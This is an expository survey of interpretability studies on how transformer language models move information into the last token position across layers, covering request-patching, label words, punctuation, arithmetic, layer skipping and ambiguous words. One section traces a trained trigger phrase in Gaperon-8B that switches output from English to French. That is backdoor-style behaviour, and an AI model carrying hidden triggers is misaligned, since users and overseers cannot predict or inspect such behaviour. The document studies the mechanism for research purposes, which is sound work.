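Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether this order appears in larger models and other tasks. They split each prompt into a context $C$, such as a story, and a request $R$, such as "What is the city of the story?". The right answer is $R(C)$. They built 15 tasks in which any request can go with any context. The tasks cover question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, repeated patterns and Python type hints. They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%.

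Variengien and Winsor took two prompts from the same task and patched the last position's state from prompt 1 into prompt 2. Prompt 1 might pair a story about Alice in London with a request for the city, and prompt 2 might pair a story about Bob in Paris with a request for the main character. Above the patched layer, the last position continued from prompt 1's state but attended to earlier positions from prompt 2. They repeated this at every layer, with 100 random pairs of prompts per task.

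In Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, the answer to story questions depended on the layer of the patch:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13 | Prompt 2's request on prompt 2's story | "Bob" |
| 15 to 16 | Prompt 1's request on prompt 2's story | "Paris" |
| Above 27 | Prompt 1's request on prompt 1's story | "London" |

The middle result is the most informative because "Paris" is not the right answer to either original prompt. By layer 15, the state at the last position contains the request for a city, in a form that works on an unrelated story, but no detectable trace of London. Variengien and Winsor call this intervention request-patching. The accuracy of the combined answer jumped from 0 to its maximum between layers 14 and 15.

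They measured success by the probability of the combined answer, scaled so that 1 is the model's usual probability for a correct answer. This score was at least 0.7 in 98 of the 106 pairs and above 0.9 in 56 of them, according to Alexandre Variengien's summary of the work. On story questions, patches at roughly 40 to 80% of the model's depth worked in every model family. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state represents the question's meaning more than its wording or position.

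In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task. In the other models it varied more and was usually lower for repeated patterns. Variengien and Winsor don't know whether the size or the architecture of Llama 2 70B explains its consistency across tasks, since Falcon 40B doesn't show it.

The model probably does much of the work of interpreting the question at the question's tokens, over several layers, before attention brings the result to the last position. The patch shows only when the result arrives there, so the jump between two layers doesn't mean that the model interprets the question within one layer.

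An example with repeated patterns shows more clearly what a request contains. Variengien took the state from the end of "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:", where the right continuation is "K", and put it at the end of "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", where the right continuation is "E". The model answered "3", the value that follows "B" in the receiving prompt, so the state had carried the specific item to look up, "B". A general instruction to repeat the earlier pattern would have given "E". States can also carry general instructions inferred from examples, which is the basis of function vectors.

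### Stable layers, changing heads

A patched run might reach the right answer through an unusual mechanism. To check this, Variengien and Winsor built ordinary prompts that combined the story of prompt 2 with the question of prompt 1. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that copy the answer behaved almost the same after the patch as they did on these ordinary prompts. Their attention to the answer was 7% lower on average, and their direct effect on its score was 11% lower.

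Attention alone didn't explain the result. When Variengien and Winsor forced every head to attend to the story as it would for the new request, but left the old request in place, the new answer got an average probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 under request-patching. The late MLPs contributed much less to the new answer when the old request was still present. They may have been counteracting an answer that didn't fit the request, though nobody has tested this directly.

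The heads and MLPs involved varied far more between prompts than the layers did. Only 18% of the components that contributed most to an answer were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when the measurement was repeated on the same prompt. Some heads copied only a particular city, such as Cusco. A researcher who maps the circuit on a single prompt may therefore find the right range of layers but mostly the wrong heads for other prompts.

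Request-patching can also protect a model against text that distracts it from the question. Variengien and Winsor inserted a Russian sentence that named a different city and repeated it seven times, which lowered Pythia-12b's accuracy from 100% to 15.5%. They then replaced the state of the last position with one from a single trusted prompt that asked the same question, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. In Pythia-410m, the same method raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% against a different distracting text. The misleading city was still in the prompt and available to later layers, so the distraction must have worked largely by changing the request. The test covered only one question, with one-token answers.

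### Label words collect the examples

In a few-shot prompt, which gives worked examples before the real question, much of the information reaches the last position through the examples' labels rather than directly from each relevant word. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied prompts such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and a third without a label. They used GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on four classification tasks: sentiment, emotion, news topic and question type.

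They estimated the importance of each attention link in layer $l$ by multiplying its weight by the sensitivity of the loss to that weight, summed over heads:

$$I_l=\left|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

In GPT-2 XL, links from the example text to the label words were prominent in the lower layers, and links from the label words to the last position dominated in the upper layers. The upper layers here start at about the midpoint, so the result shows only roughly where the shift happens.

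To test the first step, Wang and colleagues blocked attention from the label words to all earlier text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably, while doing the same to an equal number of other words in those layers had little effect. This comparison is more useful than the result for the last five layers. Blocking the label words there did almost nothing, but nearly any account would predict that with so few layers left.

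Wang and colleagues used compression to test how much information from the examples the label words hold. They removed the examples and kept only the states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:" at every layer.

| What remains of the examples | Accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States of label and formatting words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
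| States of formatting words and other words, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Only the text of the labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The labels' states do far better than their text, so they must contain information from the examples. But the best random choice of other words comes within about 3 points of the labels' states in both models, which suggests that many positions hold part of this information. The labels' states have a clearer advantage in reproducing the model's original predictions, with 89% agreement in GPT-J compared with 71% for the best random choice.

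For the second step, attention from the last position to each label predicted the model's answer fairly well in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, training only multipliers for this attention raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Changing how strongly the last position attends to the labels therefore changes the answer, although results with trained multipliers don't show how the model chooses without them.

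### Punctuation as a store of earlier text

Full stops can serve a similar purpose, but this varies widely between models. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?". They set states to zero at one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as sufficient at a layer if accuracy stayed high with only full stops and question marks left, and as necessary if accuracy collapsed when they removed only punctuation.

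Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. GPT-2's five included its top layers, where the question mark alone was sufficient. This is expected, since the question mark seems to be the last token of these prompts.

Patching the first sentence gives better evidence. Swapping its words for those of another sentence worked best in the lowest layers, then lost most of its effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping only the full stop after it worked best at layer 4, about where swapping the words stopped working. In DeepSeek, the success rate for the full stop jumped from about 20% to 60% at that layer and then fell back. One would expect this if the sentence's content moves into the full stop and later positions soon read it from there. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

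Success rates in these experiments also have a floor. When Chauhan and colleagues patched the last word of a rule such as "All blue things are nice", the model gave the expected answer about 40% of the time even when the patch was at the top layer. Changing an earlier position after the last layer can't affect the answer, so the model would probably give the expected answer about 40% of the time without the patch. Chauhan and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence that the models keep processing the word in every layer.

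Setting most of a layer to zero can also mislead. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark's state was kept, but low when all states except those of the full stops were kept. Accuracy fell even though more of the original information was kept, which suggests that the model was reacting to an unnatural mixture of states. All three models did poorly on these problems before training, so the reliance on punctuation may be partly a product of that training.

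### A trigger phrase that switches the language

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a phrase whose effect on the output is easy to measure. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, trained it to switch from English to French after three particular Latin words. These words make up nine tokens, the last of which is also the last token of the prompt.

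Kulumba and colleagues applied causal tracing to the trigger, restoring the last position at one layer at a time. The preference for French came back mainly between layers 3 and 7 (counting from zero), so by layer 7 the last position had collected most of what it needed from the other eight tokens. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The depth at which the preference returned depended partly on the type of corruption. At layer 3, restoration recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did. From layer 7 upward, the two types of corruption gave very similar results.

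Attention knockout gave a different result. When Kulumba and colleagues erased the trigger tokens' keys and values in one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 stood out. Layer 0 matters because the model must join the pieces of each Latin word before it can recognize the phrase. Shuffling the nine tokens disabled the trigger, but five of the six possible word orders, including the original, worked at least 96% of the time.

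The result at layer 17 is harder to reconcile with a transfer that is nearly complete by layer 7. Blocking only the layers above layer 7 did no harm, so the model evidently needs nothing more from those tokens after that point. The evidence for a second transfer at layer 17 is also weak. Restoring that layer's attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and removing the output didn't reliably stop the switch. One possible explanation for the layer 17 result is that the erased tokens include the last position, in which case the knockout also prevents that position from reading its own state.

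Between layers 17 and 26, a probe trained to detect French classified the state of the last position as English, but replacing that state with a corrupted one stopped the switch. The final layer's MLP supplied about 62% of the effect. The last position therefore held the trigger's information through most of the network's layers, in a form that a reasonable probe missed.

### Binding names to their attributes

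A prompt with several people and places adds a further problem. After "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand", a model that is asked about Alice has to keep track of which country belongs to whom. Variengien's summary compares request-patching with work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who propose that the model marks related words with a shared tag, called a binding ID. In simplified form, the states are

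$$x_{\text{Alice}}\approx \text{Alice}+b_1,\quad x_{\text{France}}\approx \text{France}+b_1,\quad x_{\text{Bob}}\approx \text{Bob}+b_2,\quad x_{\text{Thailand}}\approx \text{Thailand}+b_2$$

so the model can find Alice's country by looking for the same tag.

Two interventions support this. Replacing the states of "France" with those of "Bolivia" from another prompt changes the answer about Alice to "La Paz", so Bolivia is now linked to Alice in place of France. Adding the difference between two tags changes the answer to "Bangkok", so the link can change while the names and countries stay the same. The tags don't depend on the exact positions of the words, unlike the pointer in GPT-2 small. In multiple-choice questions the model seems to use a different method, which combines the name and the attribute in a single token's state.

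The first of these interventions replaces the states at every layer, so it can't show at which layers the tags form. Request-patching roughly locates the lookup. In one of Variengien and Winsor's tasks, the prompt lists 50 blue, 10 red and 20 green pencils, and the model must give the number for one colour. A patch in the middle layers changes which colour the model looks up, but the number still comes from the receiving prompt, so the last position must read the number in later layers. It is unknown whether that position first converts a name or colour into a tag. Variengien suspects that it does, and that the type of attribute comes next.

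### Whether the request always comes first

The request should reach the last position before the content does, because an attention head there can select "Valencia" for being a city only if its query already reflects that the prompt asks for a city. The model could instead bring in every candidate early and choose among them later, but this would take up space in a state of limited size. The middle-layer patches show no sign of this early retrieval, since nothing from the first story affected the answer.

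Factual recall follows the same order if we treat the relation as the request and the subject as the context. Geva and colleagues found this order in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Variengien and Winsor's patching experiments extend the finding to other model families, including Llama 2 70B, where a patch at layer 42 changed the relation but not the subject.

The clearest exception is the simplest task, repeated patterns, where request-patching had only a weak effect in large models. In this task, the last position needs only the item to look up and one induction head to find its partner. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough heads to do both steps several times, in overlapping layers. One copy of the mechanism may already have found the answer while another is still receiving the request. No layer would then contain the request without the answer, even though each copy works in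 the usual order.

The order also applies only to the last position. Label words and full stops collect content in the lowest layers, long before the request at the last position is complete, and the Latin trigger involves no separate lookup. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) find that during mathematical reasoning, heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B combine information while heads in the outer layers mainly preserve it. Their measure uses only the strength of each head's output over time, so it can't be used to distinguish a request from an answer.

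The depth of the boundary also varies. The request arrives around the middle layers in Pythia-2.8b and Llama 2 70B, but the pointer arrives about two-thirds of the way through the layers in GPT-2 small. A researcher who wants to replace a question without replacing the answer must therefore find the right layer separately for each model, and often for each task.

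## The depth at which transfer to the last position ends

If swapping "Italy" for "France" at an earlier position has no effect in the upper layers, the last position may already hold the information needed for the answer, which the remaining layers then process. The transfer boundary is the layer after which changes to earlier positions no longer alter the answer. In several experiments with short answers, it falls between the middle of the network and about two-thirds of the way up. Its depth varies with the task, and longer answers still seem to depend on some attention in the upper layers.

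### Random, frozen and missing states

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. Besides swapping countries, they tested this by altering the states of all positions before the current one, without retraining the model. After some layer $c$, they either replaced each earlier state with a random vector of the same length or shuffled its entries. They also skipped attention entirely from a given layer upward.

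A gentler version freezes the earlier states. Every higher layer then computes its keys and values for position $j$ from the state after layer $c$:

$$k_j^{\,l}=W_K^{\,l}\,x_j^{\,c},\qquad v_j^{\,l}=W_V^{\,l}\,x_j^{\,c}\qquad\text{for every } l>c$$

If randomizing the states of the earlier positions doesn't reduce accuracy, then accuracy no longer depends on their content. If freezing those states doesn't reduce accuracy, the last position may still be reading from them, but they need no further processing.

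Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested three 32-layer models on naming country capitals (194 questions), answering questions about a given paragraph from the SQuAD benchmark, and summarizing news articles. These models were very poor at adding single digits, so for that task Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma-7B, a model trained further on mathematics.

| Task | Frozen states | Random or shuffled states | No attention |
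|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Normal accuracy from about layer 15 | Normal from about layers 20 to 25 | Similar to shuffling |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B normal from about layer 20, Yi-6B from 25, Mistral-7B only from 30 | Llama2-7B normal from about layer 25; the others never fully | Llama2-7B normal from about layer 27 |
| Summaries | Llama2-7B normal from about layer 20; Mistral-7B slightly worse | Only Yi-6B reaches normal quality | Similar to shuffling |
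| Single-digit sums | Normal from layer 16 | Normal only in the top 10% of layers | Chance level throughout |

For capitals, the gap between freezing and randomizing suggests that the state at "Italy" is complete near the middle of the network and that information from it reaches the last position over the next five to ten layers. This matches the account of factual recall, in which the subject's state is ready well before attention extracts the answer.

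Mistral-7B is the clearest exception. On capitals, it tolerated freezing the earlier positions from about the middle layers onward, but on SQuAD it needed almost every layer of processing at those positions. SQuAD answers and summaries also run to several tokens, so the altered positions include words the model has just generated, and errors can accumulate.

Random states can also cause damage unrelated to lost content. They overwrite the attention sink at the first token, so heads that normally add almost nothing may add noise. The randomizing tests may therefore place the boundary too high.

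### A sharp boundary in addition

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) reports a much sharper boundary in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, on prompts such as "Calculate: 347+215 = ". The model's tokenizer gives every whole number up to 1,000 its own token, so the model predicts each answer in one step, and it gets about 99% of them right. Yan took pairs of prompts with different sums and patched states from one prompt into the other, either at the last position or at all the others. A patch counted as successful only if the model then gave the exact sum from the prompt that supplied the states.

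| Layer of the patch | Success when patching all earlier positions | Success when patching the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | About 99% | 0% |
| 17 to 32 | About 0% | 100% |

Yan then set the attention output to zero at every position, from a chosen layer to the top. On prompts the model normally answers correctly, removing attention in layers 17 to 32 lowered accuracy to about 0%, while removing it in layers 18 to 32 kept it at or above 99.9%. Layer 17 is therefore the last layer in which this task needs attention. Yan used the layers above it to edit single digits of the answer.

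Yan's text describes removal from layer 17 upward as harmless, which differs from the table by one layer. The patching results support the table, because if a patch on the earlier positions after layer 16 still changes the answer, attention in layer 17 or above must be carrying the patch's effect to the last position. The main text numbers the layers from 1 to 32, but the appendix numbering ends at 31, so the boundary is uncertain by about one layer.

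*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same depth by restricting attention in Llama-3-8B. It divided the model's layers into three stages. In the first, no position receives specific information about the other numbers in the sum. In the second, only the last position can attend to the others. In the third, the last position can attend only to itself and the marker at the start of the text.

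To enforce the first stage, they replaced each state after layer $c$ with an average over other prompts $s'$ that have the same token in the same place:

$$\tilde x_t^{\,c}=\mathbb E\left[\,x_t^{\,c}(s')\;\middle|\;s'_t=s_t\right]$$

The replacement for the "20" in "42+20+15" is an average over many sums with 20 in the middle. It still represents a 20 in the middle of a sum but no longer contains anything about the 42. Four simpler replacement methods, such as using the input vectors or letting each position read only itself and the start marker, reduced accuracy to zero.

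With 15 layers in the first stage and only two in the second, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums it had originally answered correctly. The two transfer layers are 16 and 17, counting from one (Mamidanna and colleagues count from zero). Accuracy collapsed if the first stage included layer 16 or the second ended before layer 17. With the same two transfer layers, the model still solved only 71% of the two-number multiplication problems it had originally answered correctly.

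Mamidanna and colleagues also cut the last position off from the other tokens in a single layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped sharply on all eight types of calculation when they did this in layer 16, and on all but two when they did it in layer 17. Factual recall in GPT-2 XL was less sensitive to single-layer blocks, so addition seems to have fewer backup routes. Addition also uses few heads, since accuracy on three-number addition was still 95.5% after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers. Of the important heads that remained, one in layer 17 attended mainly to the first number, and two in layer 16 to the second and third.

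This division of labour doesn't fully fit Yan's results. If two-number addition worked the same way, a patch on the earlier positions between layers 16 and 17 would combine one number from each prompt and produce neither prompt's sum. Yan found no layer with such a mixed result, and the reason is unclear.

Both studies support the idea that the upper layers process information that has already reached the last position. Using the logit lens, Mamidanna and colleagues found the correct sum among the top three tokens only from around layer 24, several layers after the numbers had reached that position.

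### Why the arithmetic results disagree

Skipping attention reduced Llemma-7B to chance on single-digit sums, but Llama-3-8B could add three-digit numbers without any attention above layer 17. The two interventions are almost identical because both remove everything that attention adds. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also dropped the normalization before attention, but this has no further effect in a standard layer, where only the attention heads use its output.

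Number tokenization is an unlikely explanation, because a single digit is normally one token in either model. But tokenization does limit how far the Llama-3-8B results generalize, because Qwen and Gemma models split longer numbers into digits. They have to assemble each number before writing the answer over several predictions.

A more plausible explanation is how well each model has learned arithmetic. Llemma-7B solved only about 80% of the two-number sums and half of the three-number ones. Mamidanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models that are weak at arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which get fewer than 60% of two-number additions right, needed seven and eight transfer layers and still kept only about 62% and 65% of their correct answers. With two transfer layers, Llama-3-8B kept 31% of its correct answers on problems of the form A − B + C, of which it had solved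 only 30%, while Llama-3.1-8B had solved 98% and kept 97% of its correct answers. A short transfer may therefore be typical of well-learned calculations, although this is a correlation across very few models.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that arithmetic requires attention at every layer because every token in a sum matters. Yan's experiment rules this out as a general explanation, since every token matters there too, yet attention is not required at every layer.

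How attention is disabled can also change the result. Mamidanna and colleagues had to leave the start marker, an attention sink, visible because hiding it destroyed performance, but Yan removed attention to the marker above layer 17 without harm. This is probably because a head that can't attend to the marker adds content from other positions, while a head whose output is set to zero adds nothing.

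The restricted model kept all of its correct answers for direct wording such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but only 0.5% when the same additions appeared as word problems and 0.1% when they appeared as Python code. The first stage also prevents information from passing between the words of the story. That alone could cause the failure on word problems, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that transfer ends later in them.

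### What the second half of the layers adds

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for a similar change across whole solutions to math problems. They mostly used ten problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They first divided the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the state it receives. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

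The drop alone is weak evidence, because states grow longer with depth. An addition of length 10 is 20% of a state of length 50, but only 5% of one of length 200. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped individual layers and measured how much the additions of later layers changed. With $\Delta^l$ for what layer $l$ normally adds and $\bar\Delta^l$ for what it adds after the skip, the measure is

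$$\frac{\left\|\Delta^l-\bar\Delta^l\right\|}{\left\|\Delta^l\right\|}$$

In one version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to some point in the text and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. They report the largest change across prompts and positions, so the low values don't hide rare large effects. For predictions at the skipped positions themselves, the layers in the second half mattered about as much as those in the first.

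In this model, the second half of the layers therefore seems to work mainly on each position's own prediction. Skipping one layer at a time could understate their combined contribution, because other layers can compensate for the skipped one. Freezing avoids this problem because it stops all further processing at once.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at a time with an average state, in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. In a simple arithmetic problem, every token's state mattered until about the middle of the network and had very little effect afterwards. This midpoint is near the boundary Yan found in a closely related model, but it comes from a single example. The pattern was less clear for a question that combines two facts.

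The change occurs at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, the layers' additions stopped opposing the existing state and started to reinforce it at a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.75. Reasoning training didn't consistently shift this depth. The relative depth at which erasing a token's state lost its effect was also about the same in models of all sizes.

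These measures describe a general change in what layers do, which may happen at a different depth from the end of transfer for a particular answer. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the measures are unstable. One logit-lens measure placed the change in the same 28-layer model at layer 20 for one benchmark, layer 1 for another and layer 24 for a third.

### Whether the boundary belongs to the model or the task

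If the architecture fixed the boundary, it would be the same for every task in a given model. GPT-2 XL already provides a counterexample, since common phrases reach its last position well before facts do. Other tasks also differ widely in relative depth:

| Model and number of layers | Task | Earlier positions stop mattering after about layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B, 32 | Latin phrase that switches the language | 8 | 0.25 |
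| GPT-2 XL, 48 | Memorized English phrases | 22 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 | Three-digit addition | 17 | 0.53 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, 32 | Capitals | 21 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, 48 | Facts | 35 | 0.73 |

The figures come from different kinds of tests, so only the large differences are meaningful. These differences fit the idea that transfer ends later when the earlier positions need more processing before they are useful.

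Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B didn't rely on later layers for harder mathematics or for questions that combine more facts, and Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Qwen2.5. But both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used family stories with a one-word answer. A story might state that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories in the main tests required two to ten such steps. The researchers changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the model's original internal state either at that word or at the last position, one layer at a time. The models had between 120 million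 and 14 billion parameters.

In longer stories, restoring the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer, so the word's information spread to other positions sooner. The last position also began to receive the information earlier on average, but this second result did not hold in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues conclude that models generally use more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain is longer. Most models added the last relation in the story last, so transfer to the last position can end at different depths for different words in the same prompt. Each combination of model and story length included at most 30 examples.

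Training can also move the boundary. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, on these stories in two ways. When they adjusted only the attention parameters, by adding small matrices, the model used about the same range of layers as before but picked up the first relation at a much later layer. When they retrained all the parameters, the transfer spread over far more layers. The fully retrained model lost its general language ability, so it is an extreme case, but it shows that the same architecture can do the same task with different boundaries.

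The boundary also depends on which part of the answer is being transferred. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues took the last position's state from a prompt that asks whether a text is positive or negative and patched it into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after patches in the lower layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches in the upper layers. The set of possible answers had therefore reached the last position by the upper layers, though the model might not yet have chosen between them.

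### Answers of many tokens

Yan warns that attention in the upper layers could become necessary again for later tokens in a longer answer. Each generated token becomes a new last position, and information has to be transferred to it separately. A boundary could still exist at each step, but a one-token test covers only the first.

Small errors also matter more in a long answer. If an intervention gives each token a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a one-token test shows 99% accuracy. Over 200 tokens, the chance of avoiding such a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

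This may partly explain why the upper layers look more important when models have to generate text. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. When they scored the models only by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle and upper layers also caused large drops.

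On GSM8K, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last, lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Removing a single attention head from the last layer could lower it by about 60 points. This is strong evidence that long solutions need some attention at the very top of the network. Song and colleagues didn't test which positions the head depends on, so the result doesn't show that it takes information from the problem's tokens.

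Tests on prompts provide better evidence about reading. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets every prompt token except the last skip roughly the last third of the layers. The last prompt token and all generated tokens pass through every layer. The skipped layers still compute keys and values for the other prompt tokens, using the last state each token reached. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze states in the same way, but here the answers can run to many sentences. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents.

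| Treatment of the prompt in the last third of layers | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full processing | 81.5% | 65.5% |
| States frozen, except at the last token | 80.2% | 63.1% |
| States frozen at every token | 77.3% | 11.5% |
| No keys or values for any token but the last | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Freezing lowered scores by only one to two points. Llama-3.1-8B lost about two points on both benchmarks and about four on HumanEval, a test of writing code. Late processing of the prompt is thus mostly unnecessary even for long answers, as Csordás and colleagues' results suggest. The exception is the last token of the prompt, which the model also uses to predict the first word of the answer. Freezing it as well was especially damaging on HotpotQA.

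Removing the prompt's keys and values from those layers made performance collapse. He et al. conclude that the upper layers need access to the prompt during generation. This may be right, but the change also removed the start of the text, and with it any attention sink. Mamidanna et al. found that hiding the start marker alone destroyed performance on one-token sums. Repeating the experiment with only the first token's keys and values kept in those layers would show how much of the collapse comes from losing the prompt's content.

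The depth at which freezing stopped hurting accuracy varied by task. With the top half of the layers frozen, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 78.5% on GSM8K but only 34.7% on HotpotQA. Questions about several documents evidently need more layers of processing at the prompt tokens.

### Savings from the upper layers

If the prompt needs little processing in the upper layers, a system can save computation by omitting that processing. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggested skipping attention in those layers and not caching their keys and values. Methods that work on longer answers are more conservative, and most still give the upper layers some information from the prompt. The method by He and colleagues needs no retraining and processes long prompts up to 1.37 times as fast.

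With a short period of retraining, a model can skip more layers. In *SwiftKV*, Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) also compute the upper layers' keys and values from one lower state, but then adjust those layers' query, key and value matrices until the model's output resembles the original's. For Llama-3.1-70B, skipping half the layers reduces the computation per prompt token from 302 to 154 billion operations. This reduction is useful because prompts at Snowflake, the company behind the method, are typically about ten times as long as the answers.

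For Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, average accuracy over several benchmarks fell by less than half a point when the prompt tokens skipped a quarter of the layers, and by one to two points when they skipped 40 to 50%. Beyond that it dropped quickly, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about seven points at 62.5%. Qwen2.5-14B lost 7.4 points at 50%, so a depth that is safe for one model family can be too shallow for another. Because retraining lets the upper layers adapt to the frozen states, these figures do not directly measure the original model's boundary.

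In Qiao and colleagues' method, neighbouring upper layers can also share one set of keys and values. If half the layers share in groups of four, the cache shrinks by $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34$, or 37.5%. Freezing alone saves computation but not memory, because every layer still stores its own keys and values.

Other methods reduce how many prompt tokens the upper layers can read. *FastKV* (2025) reports that the tokens receiving the most attention change quickly from layer to layer up to about layer 15 and then stay much the same, so it processes the full prompt in the lower layers and only a selection of tokens in the upper ones. *TokenGate* (2026) learns which tokens to keep. Above a chosen layer, new tokens can attend only to the selected prompt tokens and the text generated so far, but in the lower layers they can by default still attend to the whole prompt. Stable attention to a few tokens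 could mean that the upper layers still take content from them, or that some of them serve as attention sinks.

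## When information arrives too late in the layers

If the last position stops receiving information from earlier positions around layer 20, anything computed at those positions in layer 25 comes too late to affect the answer. The model can then answer wrongly even though it has computed the right information. Researchers have studied this failure mainly with words whose meaning depends on context and with questions that need one fact to look up another. In both cases, copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one often produces the right answer. It is harder to establish how many of the original errors happened because information arrived too late.

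### Race conditions

Suppose a prompt begins "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank" and then asks whether he can use an ATM there. The state at "bank" must incorporate information from "fishing" before the question's tokens read it. Otherwise, they read a state that represents a financial bank. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) compares this to a race condition, a software fault in which two processes run in parallel but work properly only if one finishes first. Here, one process carries information from "fishing" to "bank", and the other carries information from "bank" to the question. Both proceed through the layers at the same time, with no mechanism to ensure that the first finishes before the second begins.

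Lepori and colleagues tested the idea with three sets of yes/no questions. The first used 20 ambiguous words, each with a cue to its meaning, such as a fishing rod or a bank deposit. The second gave a country's capital a new name, and the third implied that a person in some profession was a man or a woman. Each case had two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and the model had to get both right to score, so random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell sharply on all three sets when the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Because the prompts are deliberately awkward, the results are better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it happens in ordinary use.

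Lepori and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. They stopped all other tokens from attending to the cue, five layers at a time. Accuracy fell when they did this in the lower layers and stayed the same when they did it in roughly the upper half. When they blocked attention to the unrelated sentences instead, accuracy rose, again only in the lower layers. Attention from the question to the ambiguous word peaked in the middle layers. At the last position, the logit lens began to separate right answers from wrong ones around layer 20. This separation appears only in averages, because the lens was biased towards "no" in the first half of the network and "yes" in the second, whatever the answer.

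In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the cue stopped mattering around layer 10. Deeper models therefore seem to have more layers in which to read context, which may be one reason they handle it better.

A Patchscope showed how the word's own state changes across layers. When the text was about a ribbon, the state at "bow" still produced a description of a bow and arrow at layer 6, but of a decorative knot at layer 8. Unrelated sentences made the correct sense appear later. On questions the model got wrong, the correct sense was also less likely to appear at any layer, so some of these errors occur because the correct sense never forms.

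### Giving the question a finished state

Lepori and colleagues then changed the state at the ambiguous word directly, using cross-patching. They took the word's state from a prompt without unrelated sentences and put it into the same layer of the harder prompt, patching only layers in the first half of the network. Accuracy rose on all three sets, so the state at that one word accounts for many of the errors.

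Back-patching copies the word's state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run and continues the run from there, so it needs no second prompt. This also raised accuracy on all three sets, which suggests that the model often computes the right meaning, but after the question's tokens have attended to the word.

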